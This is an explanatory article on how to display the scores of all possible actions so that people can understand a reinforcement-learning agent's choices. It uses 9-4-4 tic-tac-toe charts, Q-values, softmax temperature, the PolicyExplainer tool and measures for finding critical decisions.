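# Displaying the scores of all possible actions to explain a learned agent's decisions

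## What are the scores behind an agent's choice, and why show those of the actions it rejected?

An all-action score display is a way of explaining the decisions of a computer program that has learned to act. Many such programs give each available action a numerical score and then take one action, usually the one with the highest score. The display shows a person all of these scores at every decision, including those of the actions the program rejected. Researchers have built such displays for board games, a simulated taxi, a box-carrying robot and a model that recommends HIV drugs.

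Most of these programs are trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game. The environment changes and returns a reward, a number that the designers have tied to good and bad events. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Nobody writes its rules of play by hand, and training often produces a neural network whose weights a reader can't interpret. The meaning of the scores, however, can be stated in a sentence, so they are an obvious place to look for an explanation.

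### The terms, on one small board

Take a game of tic-tac-toe with X to move:

```
 .  .  X
 O  .  X
 O  X  O
```

The *state* is the situation in which the agent must decide, here the position of the pieces and whose turn it is (X's). An *action* is one thing the agent could do, here placing an X on a square. A *legal action* is one the rules allow at this step. X has three: top left, top middle and centre. An *episode* is one whole run of the task, from the empty board to a win or a draw.

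An agent's *policy* is the rule it learns in training for picking an action in each state. The agent may pick different actions at different times in the same state. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents, writes the policy as π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

Studies of score displays often use a larger version of tic-tac-toe. Both are MNK games, in which the board has M by N squares and a player wins by placing K pieces in a row. Tic-tac-toe is 3-3-3, and the version usually used in research is 9-4-4, which has 36 squares and requires four in a row to win. The board is too big for a person to guess the agent's move by luck, and most people can learn the game in minutes.

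### Four kinds of score

In the position above, O threatens to complete the left-hand column. Suppose X makes one move and both sides then fill the remaining squares at random. Whichever move X makes, two squares remain, so the game can continue in only two ways.

| X plays | Wins | Draws | Losses | Win share minus loss share | Result if O replies perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 50% | 50% | 0% | +0.5 | Draw |
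| Top middle | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 | Loss |
| Centre | 0% | 50% | 50% | −0.5 | Loss |

The fifth column is a *predicted outcome*, the agent's predicted chance of winning after that move minus its predicted chance of losing. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, gave their 9-4-4 agent this score. It runs from −1 to +1 and loses some information. Top middle gets a 0 because the chances of winning and losing cancel out, but a move that led to a certain draw would also get a 0.

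An *action value*, or Q-value, is more general. It means the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes this action now and follows a stated policy afterwards. In symbols:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ \pi\,\right]$$

Here r is the reward at each step, 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and γ is 1, the action value under random play equals the win share minus the loss share. If γ is 0.9 instead, the value of top left falls from 0.5 to 0.45, because its wins come one move later. The value of top middle falls from 0 to −0.05, because its losses come one move sooner than its wins.

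An action's value depends on the policy in the formula as well as the discount. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained their network to estimate the *optimal* action value, Q*, which assumes the best possible play from the next step on. The same move can have quite a different value under the agent's own, imperfect policy.

Action values are also not always in units that a player would recognise. Scores vary a great deal from one Atari game to another, so Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward in training with 1 and every negative reward with −1. A Q-value from that network therefore estimates a discounted count of good events minus bad ones, rather than expected game points.

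An *action probability* means how often the agent would take this action if it met the same state many times. Some agents learn probabilities directly. Others compute them from another score, commonly with the softmax function:

$$p(a)=\frac{e^{\,\text{score}(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{\,\text{score}(b)/T}}$$

The temperature, T, sets how strongly the agent favors its highest-scored action. With T at 1, an ordinary softmax turns the scores +0.5, 0 and −0.5 into probabilities of 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. With T at 0.1, the setting Dodge and colleagues used after training, it turns the same scores into 99.3%, 0.7% and less than 0.01%. The probabilities therefore depend on the designers' choice of T as well as the agent's rating of each action, so an action with a probability near zero need not be a terrible one.

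Programs that look ahead before they act, such as strong chess and Go programs, also keep *search statistics*, typically the number of times the search tried each move and the average result for that move. The count measures how much of the search went into a move, and it is often low for rejected moves because the search stopped exploring them early.

Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, call the win share minus the loss share "advantage". In reinforcement learning, the word usually means how much better or worse an action is than what the agent expected from the state as a whole. *BXRL*, for instance, defines it as the return the agent received minus the value of the state. That quantity can be calculated only after the agent has acted, and only for the action it took, so it could not provide the scores for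 a display of all actions.

### Three forms a learned function can take

Whether a designer can get at the scores, and how cheaply, depends on what the agent's network takes in and gives out. Koujalgi and colleagues set out three possibilities:

- state → action
- (state, action) → score
- state → scores for all actions

A function from state to action returns the choice and nothing else. Given the board above, it would output "top left". It has no number for the centre square, and a designer who wanted one would have to build a second model to estimate it. (A network that outputs a probability for each action does not belong here, since it returns a full list of scores.)

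A function that takes a state and an action and returns a score can be run on any action, but only one at a time. The designer feeds in the board together with "top left", runs the network, then feeds in the board with "top middle" and runs it again. Each run is called a *forward pass*. A complete display needs one pass per action, so a 9-4-4 board would take 36 passes at every decision. Mnih and colleagues abandoned this design, which earlier work had used, and gave as their reason that the number of passes grows with the number of actions. An agent that picks the highest-scored action has to compute all the scores anyway, and they wanted to speed this up rather than explain the agent's choices.

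They put only the state into the network and gave it a separate output for each action, so that a single pass yields every score. Their networks had between 4 and 18 outputs, one for each valid action in the game. This design is now standard for agents of this type. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints code for such a network, which returns six Q-values if the environment has six actions. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, except when it moves at random to explore. This helps the designer of a display, because the scores of the rejected actions are already in memory when the agent chooses, so the display can show them without running the network again.

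The agent that Dodge and colleagues built for 9-4-4 shows the whole path from board to move:

1. The program codes the board as two grids, one for the agent's pieces and one for the opponent's.
2. A convolutional neural network, a type suited to grids and images, takes in both grids and outputs a predicted share of wins, losses and draws for each of the 36 squares.
3. The program subtracts the loss share from the win share, which leaves one score per square.
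4. It rules out the illegal squares and turns the remaining scores into probabilities with a variant of softmax.
5. It draws a move at random according to those probabilities, which nearly always gives a move at or close to the top score.

A display could show any of the intermediate results. Dodge and colleagues chose the scores from the third step and laid them out in three ways: by decision, by board square and by rank. They included the occupied squares, which a well-trained agent scores very low.

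Koujalgi and colleagues note that a function from state to all scores is harder to learn than the alternatives, because the network has to get a whole set of numbers right, while a state-to-action function only has to pick the best action. To train such a function, Dodge and colleagues had the program try the available moves at a position, play ten random games to the end from each, and use the resulting shares of wins, losses and draws as the targets. They accepted the harder learning problem because a single pass through the network then gave them material for explaining every option, fast enough for an interactive program on an ordinary computer.

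This arrangement also works only if there are few enough actions for the network to have an output for each one. In the strategy game StarCraft, as DeepMind set it up for its agent, a player has on average about 10²⁶ legal actions at each step, which is too many for any network to have an output for each or for any screen to show.

### "Why this and not that?"

The reason to show people the scores of rejected actions comes from research on what people want when they ask for an explanation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that every why-question has an "implicit *rather than*." Somebody who asks why a car took road A wants to know why it took that road instead of another, and a good answer might be that the other route was slower. Such explanations are called contrastive, and *BXRL* cites work by Peter Lipton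 and Tim Miller for the view that good explanations generally take this form. Lipton added that the answer has to point to a difference between what happened and what did not.

The score of a rejected action is the most direct information an agent can supply for such an answer. Suppose the agent plays top left on the small board and a spectator asks why it did not play top middle. The chosen move's score of +0.5 doesn't explain the choice by itself, since top middle might have scored +0.5 too. If the display also shows top middle's score of 0, the spectator can see a *margin*, the difference between the scores of two actions at the same decision, of 0.5. The predicted outcomes behind the scores show where this margin comes from. Both moves are predicted to win half the time, but the remaining games are draws after top left and losses after top middle. This is the kind of difference Lipton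 asked for, and anyone who knows the game can connect it to the threat in the left-hand column.

Well before anyone built these displays, researchers in human-computer interaction had sorted explanations by the question they answer. Brian Lim, Anind Dey and colleagues, who studied applications that react to a user's surroundings, called these categories "intelligibility types". A *Why* explanation tells the user why the system did what it did, and a *Why Not* explanation tells them why it didn't do something else. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) cite this work in *Why?* for the finding that people ask intelligent systems these two questions more than any others.

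The finding has limits. Koujalgi and colleagues summarise research in which people wanted *Why* information when a system did something unexpected, but in strategy games and smart homes sometimes put *What* information first, meaning what the system is doing or has done. A spectator who finds the agent's move sensible may not need the scores of the 35 other actions.

### What the agent computed

Mishra and colleagues' tool, PolicyExplainer, shows the scores of all actions but leaves them out when it explains why the agent rejected one. For each state, it draws a row of small rectangles, one per action, coloured by Q-value. To ask why the agent did not take another action, the user drags from the chosen action to that one. The tool then finds the most similar state in which the agent would have taken the other action, and shows two rules side by side, one for each choice, in terms of features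 such as position or remaining capacity. The rules come from a decision tree, a simple and readable model that Mishra and colleagues fitted to the agent's policy and that reproduces at least 99% of its choices.

In one of the worked examples, a robot that can hold two boxes has learned to carry only one at a time. An imagined user sees it pass a second box despite having room and checks the Q-values, which are slightly lower for picking the box up than for moving on. The robot's choice matches its scores, but the user is still puzzled. The rules show that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. They don't explain how training led it to score picking up a second box lower than moving on.

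The scores can also be a poor guide to the task itself. On the small board, top middle scores 0 under random play, which looks like an even chance, but an opponent who notices the left-hand column wins on the next move. An agent trained on random games, as the 9-4-4 agent was, would give top middle a 0 even if it had learned perfectly from those games. The 0 would accurately reflect what the agent computed, but it would be wrong about the prospects against a competent player and would not explain why the agent arrived at that number.

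## How can all the scores be laid out on a screen?

A single decision on a 9-4-4 board produces 36 scores, and a display has to fit them alongside the scores of earlier decisions. Dodge's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, prints the agent's complete log of one decision, so readers can follow the numbers from the board to the move.

### One decision in numbers

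The agent plays X, and it is X's turn:

```
     A  B  C  D  E  F  G  H  I
 1   .  .  .  X  .  O  O  O  .
 2   .  .  .  .  X  .  X  .  .
 3   .  .  X  O  X  .  X  X  .
 4   .  .  .  O  .  .  O  O  O
```

The network that evaluates this position has eight layers. Five are convolutional and work on small patches of the board, two combine information from the whole board, and the last maps each output to a value between 0 and 1. The network makes a prediction for every square, including the 15 that already hold a piece.

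For F3, the network predicts 61.8% wins, 37.7% losses and no draws, giving a score of +0.24. All 35 other squares score below zero. The program overwrites the scores of the 15 occupied squares with −1, the lowest possible score, which in practice rules them out. Of the other empty squares, D2 has the highest score, −0.13. The softmax step gives F3 a probability that the log prints as 1. The agent plays there and wins with four in a row from E3 to H3.

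F3 wins immediately, so a perfect prediction would have been +1. This log comes from a mutant agent, a copy of the trained agent with random noise added to one layer of its network, and the noise may have caused part of the error.

The log also shows why a designer would rather display the scores than the probabilities. Dodge kept a random draw in the last step so that two agents would not replay the same game every time they met. But he wanted a few good moves to receive nearly all the probability, because if 35 poor moves kept 2% each, an excellent move would be left with only 30%. So he lowered the softmax temperature from 20 to 0.1 during training. A chart of the resulting probabilities would have shown one full square and 35 blanks here, while with the scores a reader can still tell D2 from the worst move on the board.

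### From one decision to a whole game

The agent made eight decisions in this game, so it produced 288 scores. A table with a row for each square and a column for each decision would be tedious to read, so Dodge and colleagues plotted the scores in three charts below the game board. All three charts put the score on the vertical axis, but they differ in what the horizontal axis shows and how they group the scores.

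The small example below uses invented numbers to make the differences easier to see. It shows the scores of four of the 36 squares, called R, S, T and U, over an agent's first three decisions. Bold type marks the move the agent took each time.

| Square | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | **+0.4** | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| S | +0.2 | 0.0 | **+0.6** |
| T | 0.0 | **+0.4** | −1.0 |
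| U | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The agent takes R, then T, then S. The opponent takes U just before decision 3 and otherwise plays elsewhere on the board.

### Scores Through-Time: one column per decision

In Scores Through-Time, the horizontal axis is time. Whenever the agent makes a decision, a new column appears with one small rectangle for each square, placed at the height of its score. The rectangle for the chosen move has the agent's colour, and the others are grey and partly transparent. With an asterisk for the chosen move, the example looks like this:

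```
 +0.6                     S*
 +0.4     R*      T*
 +0.2     S,U
  0.0     T       S
 -0.2             U
 -0.4
 -0.6
 -0.8                     U
 -1.0             R       R,T
          1       2       3      decision
```

Dodge and colleagues built this chart to answer the question "At each decision, how did the agent score each square?" The chart works well for the first half of that question, because a user can quickly see that the agent always chose its top-scored move and that by decision 3 this move scored far higher than the others.

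The real chart has plain rectangles where the example has letters, so the user has to point at a rectangle with the mouse to find out which square got that score. This highlights the matching square on the board. Pointing at a square on the board highlights its score in every column. Dodge and colleagues relied on this linked highlighting in all three charts.

The highlighting works less well where scores coincide, as those of S and U do at decision 1. Koujalgi and colleagues explain that if a user points at overlapping rectangles, the program highlights every square those rectangles represent. Overlaps are common with 36 rectangles in a column, and the ten people who tried the charts in Dodge and colleagues' study named overlaps as this chart's main weakness. One said that the grey shading "gets a little weird".

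Another participant found the chart familiar because it resembled the win-probability graphs in sports coverage. This resemblance helps but could also mislead, because a sports graph follows a single estimate through the match, and 0% on it means no chance of winning. In *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the three charts as a web page with a score axis from −100% to 100%, where 0% means that the agent predicts equal chances of winning and losing.

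### Scores On-the-Board: one chart per square

Scores On-the-Board splits the same material into 36 small charts and arranges them like the squares of the board. Each chart shows the history of one square, with time running from left to right and a new dot for every decision. Here are the four squares of the example side by side:

```
          R         S         T         U
 +0.6   . . .     . . *     . . .     . . .
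 +0.4   * . .     . . .     . * .     . . .
 +0.2   . . .     o . .     . . .     o . .
  0.0   . . .     . o .     o . .     . . .
 -0.2   . . .     . . .     . . .     . o .
 -0.4   . . .     . . .     . . .     . . .
 -0.6   . . .     . . .     . . .     . . .
 -0.8   . . .     . . .     . . .     . . o
 -1.0   . o o     . . .     . . o     . . .
        1 2 3     1 2 3     1 2 3     1 2 3
```

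This layout was designed to answer the question "How good is this move at different points in time?" The chart for S shows that the square's score fell somewhat and then became the highest on the board. To see this in Scores Through-Time, the user would have to point at S and pick out its rectangle in each column. The position of each small chart also shows which square it belongs to, so a run of promising squares along a row or a diagonal appears as a run of high dots. When a player takes a square, its chart gets a border in that player's colour.

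None of the dots overlap, and one participant called the chart "cleaner" than the others for that reason. But to see how the agent ranked its options at decision 3, a user has to find the last dot in each of 36 charts and compare their heights across the whole width of the display. A participant described the layout as "less easily decipherable in a quick glance". Another noticed patterns that looked meaningful but could not use them.

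### Scores Best-to-Worst: one sorted line per decision

In Scores Best-to-Worst, the horizontal axis shows rank. The program sorts the 36 scores of each decision and draws them as a descending line of rectangles, with the best square on the far left and the worst on the far right. The newest line has the agent's colour. When the next decision arrives, that line turns dark grey, and older lines fade to lighter greys. In this version of the example, each digit is the number of a decision:

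```
 +0.6     3
 +0.4     1,2
 +0.2             1       1
  0.0             2               1
 -0.2                     2
 -0.4
 -0.6
 -0.8             3
 -1.0                     3       2,3
          best    2nd     3rd     worst
```

Dodge and colleagues described this chart with the same question as Scores Through-Time, but it makes different patterns easier to see. The margin between the best and second-best squares is the drop between the first two rectangles of a line. In the example, it grows from 0.2 to 0.4 and then to 1.4. A user can also see whether the agent had many acceptable moves or just one, because a line that stays high for a while means several squares scored nearly as well as the best.

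However, sorting the scores hides which square each one belongs to. The chart doesn't show, for example, that S ranks second at the first two decisions and U ranks second at the third. Pointing at a square on the board highlights its place in every line, but when the user points at the chart itself, only the newest line responds. The grey lines also have no decision numbers, so a user may have to hover over several squares to find decision 5.

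The slope of the line can also mislead. One participant in Dodge and colleagues' study first guessed that a steep line meant a good agent, but dropped the idea after watching the lines change over several decisions. In the example, the line for decision 3 falls steeply mainly because three of the four squares are occupied.

Some of the difficulty comes from missing labels, which a designer can fix. Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, followed a team of five computer scientists as they reviewed a version of this interface. The team went through it step by step as an imagined user, a cautious person who does not want to spend time on a feature without knowing what it will give her. They decided that she would struggle to interpret the blue line and the grey line beneath it, and would not see how the rectangles related to the squares on the board.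 They also noticed that the charts stayed the same after the opponent's move, because they explain only one of the two players, and that this might make her think she had done something wrong.

The team added a legend for the colours and a tooltip that gives the predicted chances of a win, loss and draw for the square under the mouse. They also added arrows that appear briefly after either player's move and point to the score of the square just taken. The review records the problems the designers expected rather than problems users had, but Dodge and colleagues' participants, one of whom found the chart "confusing to read", made complaints that support those expectations.

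### Squares the agent can't take

All three charts include the occupied squares, with the scores they had before the program overwrote them. These squares add more clutter as the board fills. At the decision in Dodge's log, 15 of the 36 rectangles would have represented illegal moves.

Showing scores for occupied squares lets the user check whether the agent has learned that it can't play there. The network has no built-in rule against such moves and has to learn it from training targets that label every occupied square a certain loss. A score near −1 on an occupied square therefore shows that the network has learned to recognise the square as taken. It doesn't predict how a game would go, since no game can continue from that move.

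The mutant agent had mostly learned to give occupied squares low scores. In the log, 12 of the 15 occupied squares scored lower than any empty square. But D1, which already held one of the agent's own pieces, scored −0.06, the second-highest score on the board. A display limited to legal actions would have hidden this mistake, which didn't affect play because the program overwrote the score before the agent chose.

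A display that includes illegal squares without marking them can cause a different mistake. A user viewing this decision in Scores Best-to-Worst would see D1, an illegal square, in second place and could take it for the agent's second choice. The margin would then appear to be 0.30, when the best legal alternative was 0.37 behind. Scores On-the-Board avoids this problem with its coloured borders.

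Some of the network's learning also went into scoring illegal squares. Dodge points out that training penalised an error on an illegal move as heavily as an equal error on a winning one, although only the second is likely to change what the agent does. He suggests giving more weight to moves that are likely to win. Doing so would probably make the scores of illegal squares less accurate, so showing them would tell the user less.

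### Colour instead of height

Mishra and colleagues' PolicyExplainer organises its scores by state rather than by time. It shows each action as a coloured rectangle, with a coloured border around the action the agent would take. Pointing at a rectangle displays its exact Q-value.

This layout takes up very little space, so a user can compare many states at once. To help the user choose which states to look at, another panel sorts them by how much the decision matters, measured as the Q-value of the best action minus the average Q-value over all actions. Another traces the agent's path from a selected state to its goal, showing the order of events, which the rectangles leave out.

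Scores shown as colours are harder to read precisely, since people generally judge the height of a mark on a common scale more accurately than the shade of a colour. This matters in Mishra and colleagues' taxi example, where the taxi loses one point for every step and gains 20 for delivering its passenger. In one state the passenger is to the south, but moving south scores only slightly higher than moving north or east, because the taxi can drive back after a wrong turn. The right and wrong actions therefore have similar shades, and the imagined user in the example reads the values by pointing at the rectangles.

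Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning tried the tool. Four found the Q-values of certain actions intuitive. One worked out that moving south and moving west had equal values in a particular state because both routes would take the same number of steps. Another said the values matched what they expected of the agent. Eight of the ten gave the tool the highest rating for helping them identify and question alternative decisions.

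These comments show that people without special training can make sense of action values in a small, familiar task, but not how much the coloured rectangles helped. All ten preferred PolicyExplainer to a text-based alternative, but they were comparing whole interfaces, and PolicyExplainer also offered rules, maps and animations. In a separate evaluation, three HIV researchers used the tool mainly on a model that recommends HIV drugs, and one suggested replacing the Q-values with confidence values. A user can check a taxi's Q-value by counting steps, but a drug's Q-value is a sum of rewards that the designers defined, and a doctor has no everyday unit to compare it with.

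### Scores drawn on the board, and lists of lines

Players of chess and Go have long used computer analysis that shows several candidate moves at once. Go interfaces such as Lizzie mark each candidate move with a coloured disc that shows the move's predicted win rate and how many times the search tried it. The score appears where the stone would go, so the user doesn't have to match a chart to the board.

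Dodge and colleagues considered this trade-off and put their charts beside the board rather than on top of it. They accepted that this might be harder to use because the design would carry over more easily to other tasks. A board overlay also has room for only one decision at a time. Go interfaces usually add a separate graph of the win rate over the whole game, but it tracks the position as a whole, not the score of each rejected move.

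Chess programs more often print a ranked list. Each row gives a candidate move, an evaluation (usually in pawns) and the sequence of moves the program predicts will follow. From this sequence, a player can see the predicted result of a rejected move, such as the loss of a knight three moves later. None of the 9-4-4 charts can show this, because that agent scores squares without looking ahead. However, the list leaves out most legal moves, and each row takes longer to read than a single number.

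Dodge describes a similar design for a strategy game in which two players buy troops and send them down two lanes. The display is a tree with the current state at the top. The agent's five highest-valued actions appear below it, from best on the left to worst on the right. Under each action, the tree shows the opponent's strongest predicted reply and the state the agent expects to result, then repeats this sequence for a second round. Users could hide branches or open more of them. Even with so few actions, the tree spread across the screen, and one participant complained that the distance between boxes made it slow to look from one to the next.

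## Which questions about a decision do the scores answer?

A viewer who sees every score can find the agent's second choice and check whether the agent took its first choice. To work out how close a decision was, or why the agent missed a good move, the viewer also has to know how the agent turns its scores into moves.

### Second choices and close decisions

Koujalgi and colleagues give the top two scores for two decisions in the same 9-4-4 game. The agent took its top-scored square both times.

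| Agent's move | Best score | Second-best score | Margin | Odds of best over second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.2118 | 0.2009 | 0.0109 | 1.1 to 1 |
| D2 | 0.2438 | 0.2011 | 0.0427 | 1.5 to 1 |

The chosen moves scored 0.2118 and 0.2438, so the two decisions look similar from those scores alone. Each runner-up's score shows that the margin in the second decision is about four times that in the first, which is why Koujalgi and colleagues call the first decision much closer. A ranking without scores would also hide this difference, because the runner-up is second both times.

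The odds in the last column come from the softmax formula, most of which cancels out when two squares are compared:

$$\frac{p(\text{best})}{p(\text{second})}=e^{(\text{best}-\text{second})/T}$$

With T at 0.1, Dodge and colleagues' setting, the first margin gives odds of e^0.109, or about 1.1 to 1, and the second gives e^0.427, or about 1.5 to 1. If the agent could choose only between the two squares being compared, it would take the better one about 53% of the time at the first decision and 61% at the second. So both decisions were close, despite the fourfold difference in margin. With T at 0.01, the same margins would give odds of about 3 to 1 and 70 to 1, and only the first decision would be close. None of the three 9-4-4 charts shows T, so a viewer can compare two margins but can't tell from the chart how much either affects the agent's play.

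These figures are for an ordinary softmax. Dodge and colleagues used a variant called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores, so the real odds would be closer to even.

Scores further down the list can matter as well. Koujalgi and colleagues also analysed Four Towers, a game in which the agent controls a tank and attacks one of four quadrants at each decision. At one decision, its action values were 31, −28, −284 and −313 points. The agent expected to lose 59 points by taking its second choice instead of its first, and 315 by taking its third. The chosen action's score, 31, gives no hint that two of the four options were terrible. (Koujalgi and colleagues use such gaps, in points and in ranks, to give people partial credit for wrong predictions.)

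### When the agent passes over its top choice

In Scores Through-Time, the rectangle in the agent's colour sometimes sits below the top of its column, which means the agent took a move that it scored lower than another. If the higher-scored move was legal, the random draw that ends each 9-4-4 decision may have caused this. With T at 0.1, a square that scores 0.07 below the best is half as likely to be drawn as the best, one 0.23 below is a tenth as likely, and one 0.46 below is a hundredth as likely.

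Small chances add up when there are many squares. If 20 legal squares all score 0.23 below the best, the agent is ten times as likely to choose the best square as any one of them. But their combined probability is twice that of the best square, so the agent would choose one of them two times in three.

The charts show the scores and the chosen move, but not the probabilities or the random draw that selected the move. A viewer who assumes that the agent always takes the highest-scoring move might look for a strategic reason when the agent picked a lower-scoring one by chance. A designer could prevent this by printing the chosen move's probability next to its score. Showing only the chosen move's score would be worse, since the viewer wouldn't know that the agent had rated another move higher.

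Many other agents take the highest-scored action once training is over. If one of them takes a lower-scored action, the viewer should suspect a bug or an exploration setting left on by mistake.

### Three explanations for a missed win

A participant in Dodge and colleagues' study noticed that an agent had missed a winning move at move 11. The board alone can't show why. The agent may have scored the winning square too low, scored it correctly but not acted on the score, or scored two squares almost equally and picked the wrong one by chance. The table gives invented scores for each case, where W is the winning square and P is the square the agent took. The last column treats W and P as the only two options, with T at 0.1.

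| Explanation | Score of W | Score of P | Chance of taking P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong score | −0.50 | +0.20 | 99.9% |
| Right score not acted on | +0.90 | +0.20 | 0.1% |
| Near tie settled by chance | +0.22 | +0.20 | 45% |

The chosen move scores +0.20 every time, so a display of that score alone couldn't separate the three.

**Wrong score.** The coloured rectangle is at the top of the column and the winning square is well below it. Nothing in the chart marks this as a mistake, because the agent did what its scores implied. The viewer has to know the game, find the square that should have scored well and check its height. The same check works for squares the agent needs to block. One participant wrote that an agent had "very low scores for obvious defensive moves that it missed". The remedy is better training, because changing how the agent picks its moves would leave the bad score in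 place.

The scores can show that the agent rated the winning move highest but played another. In the display, the winning square is at the top and the coloured rectangle is far below it. In the table's example, the random draw would produce this about once in 1,100 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation if a viewer sees it twice in one game. The fault then lies in the steps that turn scores into a move. The 9-4-4 agent has only a few such steps, all simple, so the likely causes are a programming error, such as code that rules out a legal square, or a temperature set too high.

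In a **near tie settled by chance**, two or more rectangles overlap at the top, and the coloured one is among them. If the moves are equally good, nothing needs repair. But W wins the game at once and should have scored +1, so the near tie here is a scoring error, and the random choice only determined whether that error did any harm.

Replaying the position helps to tell these cases apart. The agent would take W about half the time if the scores were nearly tied, and almost never if it scored W far too low. It would nearly always take W on a second try if it had been unlucky in the draw, but would probably miss it again if it had a bug.

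Agents built on language models may more easily fail to act on a right score, because no fixed rule ties their choice of action to a set of scores. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three such models in a grid maze and a simulated online shop. They trained probes, simple linear models that estimate from a network's internal activity which action is better. In the maze, the probe was right and the language model's choice was wrong at 34% to 58% of decisions, depending on the model. The language model was right and the probe wrong at less than 2%. In the shop, only the probe was right at 40% to 44% of decisions, and only the language model was right at 8% to 13%.

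Luo and colleagues trained the probes on values they had worked out themselves. The results therefore show that the models contained this information, but not that they used it as a score, so they don't prove that the models scored the actions and then ignored the scores. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity along the probe's direction, its choices changed little and inconsistently. They had more success with a direction learned from how the activity differs when the values of actions differ. A chart of the probe's output would therefore show what somebody can extract from the network, which may not be what drives its choices.

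Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a similar gap between what models write and what they choose. They had Gemma 2 language models choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown rewards and reason in writing before each choice. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases the model chose the button that had given the best rewards so far, which often meant leaving others untried.

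### Whether the outlook rose or fell

The scores from successive decisions show whether the agent's estimate of its prospects went up or down. Readers can see the change by comparing the heights of the column tops in Scores Through-Time, or of the lines' left ends in Scores Best-to-Worst. Between the two decisions in Koujalgi and colleagues' game, the best score rose slightly, from 0.2118 to 0.2438.

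The chosen move's score answers most of this question by itself, but it can't show why the outlook changed. Suppose that score drops from +0.3 to −0.2. If every other legal move scores even lower, the agent rates the whole position as worse, but if another move still scores +0.3, the agent passed up a good option. One of Dodge and colleagues' participants made this kind of distinction about an agent that was losing throughout but could have had good chances at several points. Another approved of an agent whose scores fell after it missed defensive moves, since its prospects really had worsened.

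A score can rise just because fewer steps remain, even if nothing has gone unusually well. The taxi in Mishra and colleagues' example loses a point for every step, so without discounting, its best action value rises by one point with each correct step.

### Finding the decisions worth inspecting

Most decisions make little difference to the result. *CARL* (2025) tested this on a language-model agent that searches for answers to questions, by having it choose again at 294 points in 70 tasks. A new choice had almost no effect on the result at more than half of these points, while the result varied a great deal at around 10%. The spread of the scores gives a viewer with limited time a way to find that 10%.

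Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, measure the importance of a decision as the highest action value minus the lowest. In their example, a car that misses its highway exit can face a long delay, so the scores for leaving and staying on are far apart. In a city where the next turn would do just as well, the scores are close together. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use the highest value minus the average, and call a state critical if the difference exceeds a threshold. Mishra and colleagues' tool also uses this measure. A third measure is the difference between the two highest values.

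These measures can disagree completely. The first row below is the Four Towers decision from earlier, and the other two are invented.

| Scores | Highest − lowest | Highest − average | Highest − second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, −28, −284, −313 | 344 | 179.5 | 59 |
| 31, 25, 20, −333 | 364 | 95.25 | 6 |
| 31, −230, −230, −230 | 261 | 195.75 | 261 |

The second row ranks first by highest score minus lowest, because one of its actions is disastrous. It ranks last by the other two measures, because its other three actions are almost equally good. The third row ranks first by those two measures, because only one of its actions avoids a large loss. The chosen action scores 31 in every row, so a viewer who saw only that score would have no reason to inspect one decision before another.

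The highest action value minus the average is the reward an agent can expect to lose by taking one random action and then returning to its policy, if the values are accurate and the agent normally takes its top choice. In the Four Towers decision, this difference is 179.5 points. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the true criticality of a moment as the same expected loss for any given number of random steps. For more than one step, the scores at a single decision aren't enough, and estimating the loss requires simulation.

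The difference between the highest and lowest scores depends heavily on an action the agent would never take. Amir and Amir acknowledge that this measure may not make sense where there are many possible actions. On a 9-4-4 board, if the calculation includes occupied squares after the program has set them to −1, the measure almost immediately becomes the best score plus 1, however close the decision was. It is 1.24 for both the decision in Dodge's log and the choice of D2 by Koujalgi and colleagues' agent, because the best score was +0.24 each time. Yet the odds were about 40 to 1 in the first decision, where the margin over the next legal move was 0.37, and only 1.5 to 1 in the second.

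Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) had a similar problem with Pacman in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agent had nine actions, but the game turned the four diagonal moves into ordinary ones, and such redundant actions always had low values. They therefore used the margin for Pacman and kept highest minus lowest for a driving task with five actions. However, the margin can be zero even when half of the options are terrible, as when two actions are worth 31 points each and the other two −300. Highest minus lowest remains a common baseline, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it to select clips of an agent's behaviour.

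User studies suggest that choosing which decisions to show in this way helps people judge agents. Amir and Amir showed 40 people short clips of Pacman agents and asked them to pick the better of two. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.4 times as high with clips of important moments as with random clips, and clips of important moments also did better in a second experiment with 48 people. Huang and colleagues showed 60 people two driving policies, one of which failed in a few simple traffic situations. People who had seen the critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy, while people who had seen random states or a minute of driving were not. Participants in neither study saw the scores, so the benefit came from which decisions they were shown.

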